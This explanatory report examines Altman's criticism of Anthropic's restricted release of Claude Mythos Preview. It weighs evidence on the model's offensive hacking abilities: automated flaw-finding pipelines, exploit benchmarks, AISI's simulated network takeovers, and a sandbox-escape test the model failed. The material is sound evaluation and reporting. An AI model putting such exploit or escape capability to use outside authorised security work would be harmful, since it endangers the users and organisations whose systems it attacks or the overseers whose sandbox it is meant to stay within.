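# Sam Altman's "fear-based marketing" criticism of Anthropic's Claude Mythos

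## What Claude Mythos is and how Anthropic released it

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text and computer code, made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but said it would not offer it to the public, largely because the model was so good at breaking into software. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own systems first. Two weeks later Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, said on a podcast that fear was effective marketing for Mythos. Whether he was right depends largely on what Anthropic had claimed by then, whom it had told, and on what terms it was offering the model.

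### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something it should not. Suppose one brand of front-door lock opens when a person slides a strip of plastic into its lower corner. The weak corner is the vulnerability, and the strip is the exploit, a working method of taking advantage of the flaw. As long as the lock's manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Even after the manufacturer designs a better lock, a burglar can still get into any house that has the old one. Software fixes, called patches, also protect only the people who install them.

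*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, describes a real flaw in FFmpeg, a free video library that many programs rely on. FFmpeg divides each frame of some videos into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which patch of the picture. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice owns this yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which does. The program then treats an empty entry as a real neighbour, writes data outside its allotted memory, and crashes. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Human reviewers and automated tests had missed it since then.

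Carlini and colleagues did not consider this flaw critical and doubted that anyone could easily build a working exploit from it. They saw a larger jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than in its ability to find them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into exploits against that component on its own, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

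Attackers and defenders both read code, guess where it might break and run it to check, before writing an exploit or a patch. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, so the company had no separate hacking component to leave out.

They expected defenders to benefit more from the new models in the long run, but worried that attackers might benefit more in the months before then if AI companies released the models carelessly. Their precedent for the long run was the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge amounts of random input until something crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence.

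### The leak and the first warnings

The public learned about Mythos by accident on 26 March 2026, when Fortune revealed that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, traced the lapse to the company's web publishing system, which made uploaded files public by default. Anthropic blamed "human error" and removed public access to the files after Fortune contacted it.

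One of the files was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and predicted a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). It added that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

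The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic's staff wrote it before any outsider had reacted. It already contained the warning about hackers and the plan to let defenders go first, so Anthropic did not invent them afterwards to exploit the publicity from the leak. Still, the draft was copy for a product launch, with headings and a publication date. It also said that the running cost was an obstacle to wide release, a reason unrelated to hackers that Anthropic did not mention in its April announcement. The other files included a plan for a retreat at an English manor house, where the heads of large European companies would get to try unreleased Claude capabilities.

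Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also privately warning senior US officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic told the newsletter Platformer that before the launch it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power plants, banks and other essential services, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models for the government. Platformer reported this in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

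### The announcement of 7 April

The central claim of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest example it gave was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The announcement also said the model had chained together several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

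To find these flaws, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Many copies then worked on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy read the code, tested its guesses by running the program, and wrote a report if it found something. A last copy reviewed the reports and threw out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues added that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. If outsiders could do the same, far more people would be able to mount serious attacks.

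Carlini and colleagues presented the figure of "thousands" as an extrapolation from 198 reports that human contractors had checked. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were equally accurate, they would include over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more in the next category down. The 198 may not have been a representative sample, because Anthropic's practice was to send its contractors the most severe findings first.

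Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from its unpublished reports. Changing even one letter of a report changes its hash, so when Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April, though the hash cannot show that the flaw was dangerous. Independent testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), have since examined the model.

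### Why Anthropic said it was holding the model back

Anthropic explained its decision in the announcement and at more length in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. It said the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking ability, which would speed up attacks if everyone had it. The company expected other developers to reach the same level before long, perhaps including some less interested in safety. Letting defenders use the model first would give them time to repair the most important software. Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones on a less risky model, an upcoming version of Claude Opus.

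Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release. The decision was therefore a judgement call that nobody can verify by looking up a rule. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it said its eventual goal was to let customers use models of that class at scale once the safeguards were ready.

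### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and about 150 more joined in June. The terms restricted the model to security work. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

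At first the participants paid little or nothing to use the model, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, the freely shared code that most commercial products depend on. Of that, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

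After the credits ran out, Anthropic would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short word or part of one. Input is what the customer gives the model, such as code to inspect, and output is what the model writes back. At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. The $100 million was the list-price value of the use Anthropic was giving away, so no customer had to pay it. But Anthropic had also published prices for later use, and participants could reach the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many companies already buy their computing.

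### Alarm in governments and banks

On the day of the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury in Washington at short notice. Many of the bankers were already in town for an industry gathering. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs came. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners, could not attend. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

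Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News that Friday. He said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had worked everything out. Anthropic described the decision as its own, and its launch documents did not make a later release depend on the government's approval.

Canada's finance ministry and central bank also met bank executives the same Friday and discussed Mythos among other topics, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Bank of England planned talks with banks and insurers. A week later, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026).

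On the public record, the early alarm is better evidence that people found Anthropic's warning credible than that it was correct. The officials had no obvious wish to help Anthropic, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. But Anthropic had briefed the government before the launch, and a same-day meeting left almost no time for anyone to check the published claims. Some officials may have known more, because Anthropic had given the model to government organisations for testing.

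Some security specialists independently agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that in about six months, models anyone can download would be as good at finding bugs. Others already suspected a sales pitch. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt.

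### Two companies with a shared past

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. They left over safety concerns and after years of quarrels about power and credit, according to a Wall Street Journal account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. By spring 2026 both companies were moving toward stock market listings and competing for the same business customers. In March, 35.2% of American businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid OpenAI and 30.6% paid Anthropic, a gap less than half as large as a month earlier, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026). On 6 April, the day before the Mythos launch, Anthropic (2026) announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

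OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called that figure inflated in a memo to staff on 12 April. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quoted another passage, in which Dresser accused Anthropic of building its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI.

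## What Altman said on the podcast

Nine days after Dresser's memo, Altman made much the same complaint in public on Core Memory, the journalist Ashlee Vance's technology podcast. He appeared with Greg Brockman, his OpenAI co-founder, in episode 67, *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, which came out on 21 April 2026. Kylie Robison interviewed the two men alongside Vance, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter*, a newsletter article that quotes the conversation at length.

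Anthropic was a small part of the conversation. It was Altman and Brockman's first media podcast together, and the hosts asked them about ten years of OpenAI's history, the products it had abandoned, its plans for robots, and Elon Musk's lawsuit. Core Memory listed "the Mythos thing" among the topics, next to safety. The press reports quote Altman's answers but not the question, so it is unclear from them whether he or one of the hosts first brought up marketing.

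### The remark about control

Altman used the phrase "fear-based marketing" in a remark about who should control AI. The technology site Neowin printed the fullest version, which it took from Business Insider, in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". He said they could justify this in many ways, and that some of the reasons were real because there would be legitimate safety concerns. But if someone argues that they alone should control AI because they are the trustworthy ones, he said, fear-based marketing is "probably the most effective way to justify that".

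Taken literally, this means that if you want control, fear is your best argument. In the lines Neowin quoted, Altman did not name Anthropic or state that its leaders wanted control. But he was discussing Mythos, and it's hard to see whom else he could have meant.

TechCrunch's *Sam Altman throws shade at Anthropic's cyber model, Mythos* (2026) gave a harsher version of Altman's remarks. It quoted him on the smaller group of people and the many ways to justify such a thing, but ended the quotation just before he said that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

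### The bomb and the shelter

Altman also parodied Anthropic's launch. He called it "clearly incredible marketing" to tell people that you have built a bomb that is about to land on their heads, and that you will sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you pick them as a customer.

The published versions of the quote differ, and some of the differences change the meaning. TechCrunch and The AI Corner have the seller saying "we are about to drop it", while Neowin has "we were about to drop it". "Are" makes the line a threat and the payment for the shelter protection money, whereas "were" implies that the seller has already decided not to drop the bomb, which is closer to what Anthropic did when it held Mythos Preview back. The AI Corner is weak evidence for the exact wording because it seems to have tidied Altman's speech, printing "does not" in another passage where a different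 report has "doesn't".

TechCrunch also ended the quotation at the price, leaving out the condition that the seller must pick you. That condition makes the joke about a seller who decides who gets to be safe, as well as about frightening people into buying.

The full headline of Griffiths's Business Insider article, *Sam Altman compares Anthropic's Mythos to dropping a bomb*, gives the shelter's price as $100 billion. All three quotations have $100 million, so the headline figure is probably a mistake.

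### What he conceded

Altman conceded more to Anthropic than the headlines suggested. He accepted that some safety concerns were legitimate and said that Mythos was surely good at security work. According to the news site Index.vn, he also accepted that companies would have to release some "very dangerous models" in different ways. But he said he was confident in OpenAI's policies and safeguards, and that the company would "err on the side of larger releases". He said people would get more powerful technology and more responsibility with it.

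The AI Corner described Altman's alternative as a staged release. The developer releases a model to a limited audience and gradually adds protections and widens the audience, instead of holding the model back until a small group decides the world is ready.

On paper, this is close to Anthropic's goal of wider access once the safeguards were ready. OpenAI also first offered its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to vetted defenders. Both companies therefore accepted restricted release for some models, but they disagreed about how dangerous a model has to be to need it and how long the restriction should last. In the published quotations, Altman did not say where he would set that threshold or whether Mythos met it. This leaves a gap in his argument, because listeners who agree that very dangerous models need special handling can't tell from his remarks why Mythos was not one of them.

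Altman also had a commercial reason to favour large releases. In the same episode, he described OpenAI's business as buying or renting computing power and reselling it at a margin to customers whose demand he called unlimited. Such a business does better when more people can use its models. His preference may still be sincere, but since he was asking listeners to look for the business interest behind Anthropic's caution, it is fair for them to consider his too.

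### Did he call Mythos less impressive than claimed?

In TechCrunch's paraphrase, Altman said Anthropic was using fear to make its product sound "more impressive than it actually is". Neowin likewise described him as unconvinced by Anthropic's claims about the model.

None of the published quotations goes that far. Altman called the message incredible marketing, which is a judgement about its effectiveness, and a true message can be very effective. The salesman in his metaphor says he has built a bomb, and the joke works whether or not he has. Altman also conceded that Mythos was surely good at security work. The reporter's sentence therefore looks like an inference that Altman never stated.

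The inference was still reasonable, because people who complain about fear-based marketing usually mean that someone is exaggerating, and Altman said nothing in the quoted remarks to rule that out. He benefited from the insinuation without having to defend a specific claim about what the model could do.

His later comments make it less likely that he thought Anthropic's models were harmless. In November 2026 he questioned whether Anthropic's approach to AI was safe and warned that the race to build more powerful models needed more caution, as Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Both companies had released stronger models by then, so this is weak evidence of what he thought about Mythos Preview in April.

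### The attack on his home

Altman had another reason to object to frightening talk about AI. According to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house early on Friday 10 April, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. That afternoon Altman published a blog post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and that he did not want power over the technology to become too concentrated. Platformer discussed the post in the column *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

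He briefly discussed the attack again on the podcast. He said that after a first day of adrenaline and shock, he had gone through "a real depressive cycle". He added that the way Anthropic talked about OpenAI did not help, and that he hoped for calmer times. The AI Corner and Index.vn quoted the remark about Anthropic. According to Index.vn, he also complained about "doomerism" from other AI companies and how they discussed OpenAI.

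Altman's remark that a rival's talk "doesn't help" means that it adds to a hostile climate. Index.vn read it more strongly, as saying that Anthropic was partly to blame for the attack. Altman offered no evidence that the accused man had heard anything from Anthropic, let alone acted on it. Fortune reported that the groups that faced questions afterwards were Pause AI and Stop AI, which campaign against AI development.

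Platformer's columnist, who had disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, called the violence terrifying and wrong but found the blog post's appeal for calm unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI himself. If the technology might really be that dangerous, he asked, shouldn't people be expected to react?

A company could describe a real threat accurately, gain nothing from it, and still frighten a disturbed person into violence. The attack helps explain why Altman was angry about rhetoric in April, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic described Mythos honestly.

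### The memo that came first

OpenAI had already made Altman's argument before he sat down with Vance. His two remarks make the same points as Dresser's earlier line about fear, restriction and a small elite. They describe a frightening message, a seller who picks his customers, and a few people who want control. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar complaint before Dresser, accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering the previous autumn.

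Dresser's memo was about beating a competitor. She described the market as the most competitive she had ever seen, praised the demand for OpenAI's services coming through its new partner Amazon, and said Anthropic had blundered by not securing enough computing power. She promised employees that "our positive message will win over time", treating the contrast between a hopeful OpenAI and a fearful Anthropic as a selling point. That is a reason to check the accusation carefully, though it could still be accurate.

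She claimed that Anthropic had inflated its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer explained that the dispute was over sales through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. Anthropic counted the full amount as revenue and treated the cloud company's share as a cost, while OpenAI subtracted Microsoft's share and reported only the rest. American accounting standards allow either method, depending on which company is the main seller.

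Semafor had already reported the $8 billion figure, citing an anonymous source, as the amount OpenAI's revenue would rise by if OpenAI counted the way Anthropic did. If so, the figure described OpenAI's business, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether the gap at Anthropic was the same size. Dresser was right that the two companies' revenue figures were not comparable. But the memo presented an accounting difference as though Anthropic had been caught inflating its revenue, and it used a precise figure that may not have applied to Anthropic.

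Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected to the memo within days. He assumed that Dresser was sincere but denied that Anthropic's story rested on fear, restriction and elite control. "OpenAI leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic," he wrote. He worried that caricature encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. Brundage gave no evidence for his view of Anthropic in the lines that Platformer quoted, so his objection doesn't refute Dresser, but it shows that a former OpenAI insider found the description unfair before Altman repeated it to a much larger audience.

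### Four claims in one accusation

Altman's remarks contain several claims that can be true or false separately. Think of the locksmith who discovers that a popular lock opens with a strip of plastic. He warns the street and sells new locks the same afternoon, starting with the houses he likes best. His warning may be perfectly accurate even though it is good for business, and his choice of houses may be unfair even though he has no wish to control the neighbourhood. The accusation against Anthropic comes apart in the same way:

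1. Anthropic inflated the danger. Altman only hinted at this, but it is what many people heard. The evidence is what outsiders found when they tested Mythos Preview or checked the flaws it had reported, and whether cheaper models could do the same work.
2. Anthropic used fear to sell. For this to be true, the warning has to have helped bring in paying customers. It could have done so even if every word was accurate.
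3. Anthropic limited access to favoured customers. Nobody disputes that it chose who could use the model. What matters is whether it chose them for their business or because so much of the world depends on their software. Some reports of the podcast made the circle look smaller than it was, by mentioning only 11 organisations and leaving out the more than 40 others with access.
4. Anthropic's aim was to keep control of AI in a few hands. This is a claim about motive, so the best evidence is how the company behaved when it had the chance to widen access, and when someone else tried to make the decision for it.

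By August, Altman had extended his complaint about fear from Anthropic to the whole AI industry, which he criticised for dwelling on extinction and lost jobs while failing to explain what the technology was good for, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). This charge is milder than the one he made in April, because an industry can talk too much about risk without using it to sell a product.

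His worry about control also extended beyond one competitor. In the Core Memory episode, he described a possible future in which everyone becomes much richer, but perhaps ten people who learn to use AI agents and gather enough computing power become trillionaires. He could also see a future with less inequality and less wealth overall. Brockman hoped for a third, in which everybody has access to computing power. So Altman did not think that broad releases alone would stop power from concentrating among a few people.

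In a later interview, quoted on the CEOInterviews.AI page *Sam Altman*, Altman described the people he disagreed with more generously. He said the big difference between OpenAI and "some of the stricter" AI safety people was that OpenAI thought the world should accept some bad things in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. By that account, someone could want to restrict a model like Mythos because they were less willing to accept the harm, without wanting to control AI themselves. In April, he had acknowledged legitimate safety concerns but focused on the desire for control.

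## Was the danger exaggerated?

In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and turn them into working exploits. Attackers need both abilities, but defenders mostly need the first, because a programmer can usually fix a flaw without working out how to exploit it. Tests since April strongly support Anthropic's claim about exploits. Mythos Preview was also very good at finding flaws, but it is much less clear how far ahead it was of models that people could already use.

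### Hacking puzzles and simulated companies

AISI asked Mythos Preview to solve hacking puzzles and break into simulated company networks. In the puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, the testers hide a piece of text (the flag) in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to get it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

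Each puzzle tests one skill, whereas a real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure doesn't show whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment.

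These networks were easier targets than those of most real companies. AISI placed the model inside them and told it to attack. The networks had no defenders or security software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

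Anthropic included much the same warning in its system card on launch day. It added that outside testers had asked the model to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer for running untrusted code. When the sandbox was properly configured and up to date, the model found no new way to escape.

The tests may also have understated what the model could do. AISI stopped each attempt on the networks at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. At the list prices Anthropic had announced, 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output tokens, so a criminal gang could afford to let it run for longer.

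AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The same publication also tracked how long a task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest puzzles, which AISI estimated at eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt, so AISI had no puzzles hard enough to measure the model's limit.

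### Why GPT-5.5 looked like an equal

By the end of April, AISI had also tested GPT-5.5, and the first comparison was awkward for Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and had beaten Mythos on a range of puzzles. Sceptics argued that Anthropic must have been exaggerating, because the public could use GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe had followed.

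In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It said one reason Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked alike was that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's participants on 7 April was much stronger.

The other reason was that many of the tests were too easy. Both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, so those benchmarks could show little difference between them.

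Ten attempts is also a very small sample, so the gap between 2 and 3 successes means almost nothing. The later results, 6 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, aren't conclusive either. If the two models were equally good, a gap that wide would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence of a difference because, according to Epoch, every other model had failed all ten attempts there.

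The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Axios noted in the same report that OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public versions of its models and kept the less restricted ones for vetted defenders. The public never had GPT-5.5's full hacking ability, so its release couldn't show what would happen if everyone had Mythos Preview's.

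### Fifteen benchmarks in one number

Epoch AI also tried to measure the gap by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It adapted a statistical method it already used for AI in general, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. A model that does well where most others fail gets a high ability score, even if it was never tested on the easy benchmarks. A simple average would not have worked because few models had been tested on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard one can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one.

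Epoch first had to correct some of the benchmarks. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws but estimates that only 60–70% of them could lead to a complete exploit in the standard set-up, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

It then drew a straight line through the progress of the best models since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of that line each new model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), meaning that a model that good would have arrived that much later on the old trend. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5).

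Those two intervals overlap, so the index leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Epoch's data also came partly from the companies it was comparing. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, AISI's networks and two other benchmarks, ExploitBench and SCONE-bench. Anthropic ran its own model on all but AISI's networks. That is normal for a model few outsiders could use, but it makes the details of each test important.

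### Turning known flaws into exploits

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on the three benchmarks. ExploitBench is the most informative. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built it from 41 since-fixed flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an exploit. It can earn credit for 16 abilities, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each one, so a model can't earn credit with a convincing description.

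Every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level on 21 of the 41. The only other model on the scoreboard to do so managed it on 2, with the help of a proprietary system built around it. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself but gave the full records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Lee wrote that he and another expert had once discussed the approach Mythos Preview took to one flaw and dismissed it as too complex.

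On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built a working exploit from the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. It still failed on most of the flaws within the two-hour limit, even with important defences switched off. Another model could also frequently write exploits for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

SCONE-bench measures how much a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million from 12 contracts, about 75% more than the next best model. This result adds very little evidence of a lead over OpenAI, because the comparison covered only Anthropic's own models and the total depends heavily on a few valuable contracts.

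In both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the testers told the model where the flaw was. Real attackers often have this information too. When a company publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong, and many computers stay unpatched for months. In April, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote an exploit for more than half of those. If that work takes hours instead of weeks, people have much less time to install a patch before someone attacks them.

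Their paper also reported failures, which a company determined to frighten its readers could have left out. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them remotely, because Linux's other defences stopped it. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual computers separate, but couldn't produce a working exploit for it.

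### The two Firefox bugs

The most striking result in Anthropic's launch documents was that Mythos produced 181 Firefox exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6. Critics objected that most of the 181 relied on the same two bugs and that the test used a weakened version of the browser. Both objections are correct, and Anthropic's own system card contains the evidence.

The researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and ran five trials from each group, 250 in all. The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, running in a test program that imitated part of the browser but lacked its sandbox and several other defences that a real attacker would have to get past. Anthropic stated that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. The 181 successes therefore do not represent 181 different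 ways to attack the engine.

Anthropic reran the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across the tests, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. These counts are a fairer measure of the range of the model's skill than 181 against 2.

The larger numbers are still useful as a measure of reliability. The task included working out which crashes were worth pursuing, and Mythos Preview picked the same promising bugs almost every time. This matters because an attacker needs only one good way in. But the numbers don't measure how often the model would have broken into a real copy of Firefox.

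Carlini and colleagues also wrote that all the exploits they discussed worked against systems with every defence enabled. That cannot be true of the exploits in the Firefox test. The sentence introduces a passage about zero-days, so they may have meant only the exploits in that passage, but readers could easily have thought it also covered the Firefox result, the most famous number in the launch.

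### Mozilla's 271 fixes

The best public evidence on finding flaws also concerns Firefox, this time from its maker, Mozilla. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called 271 "an extraordinary number".

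Some people doubted that so many of the bugs could be serious. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rated 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months, but it released a sample of 12 early so that outsiders could judge the work. Two of the bugs were 15 and 20 years old.

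A flaw rated high may not be enough on its own to take over your computer, because Firefox has several layers of defence and an attacker usually has to combine flaws to get through them. Mozilla gives the rating when a flaw causes certain dangerous kinds of crash. It assumes that someone with enough time could exploit the flaw, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair, since Mozilla can fix a bug in the time it would take to argue about it. The 180 are therefore serious potential weaknesses, but nobody has shown that each one is a way into Firefox.

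Mythos Preview's contribution is also hard to separate from Mozilla's. Mozilla's engineers had built a system around Opus 4.6 that sent copies of the model to search different files, ran tests to confirm each suspected bug, removed duplicates and passed the rest to programmers. When Mythos Preview arrived, they plugged it into that system. Mozilla credits both the stronger model and its own better methods for the improvement, and has not published a comparison of two models searching the same code with the same budget.

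Mozilla still fixed far more security bugs overall in April 2026 than in a typical month of 2025, 423 compared with 20 to 30. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111, about a third of them also with Mythos Preview. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as the world's best security researchers, but had seen no bug that an elite human could not have found. The danger therefore lay in the quantity and cost of expert work, and there was no sign of a new kind of attack that people couldn't understand. Some of Firefox's older defences also worked. The engineers had earlier redesigned part of the browser to block a whole class of attacks, and when they read the model's logs they found it repeatedly trying such attacks and failing.

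### Better models or more searching?

Other companies saw a similar rise. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in searching. Anthropic was giving participants up to $100 million in usage credits, and companies that had just heard an alarming warning had good reason to look harder. More searching would turn up more flaws even if the new model were no better than earlier ones. Epoch therefore couldn't tell how much more Mythos Preview would find than an earlier model with the same budget. It found better evidence that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, two narrower advantages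 that save a lot of human work.

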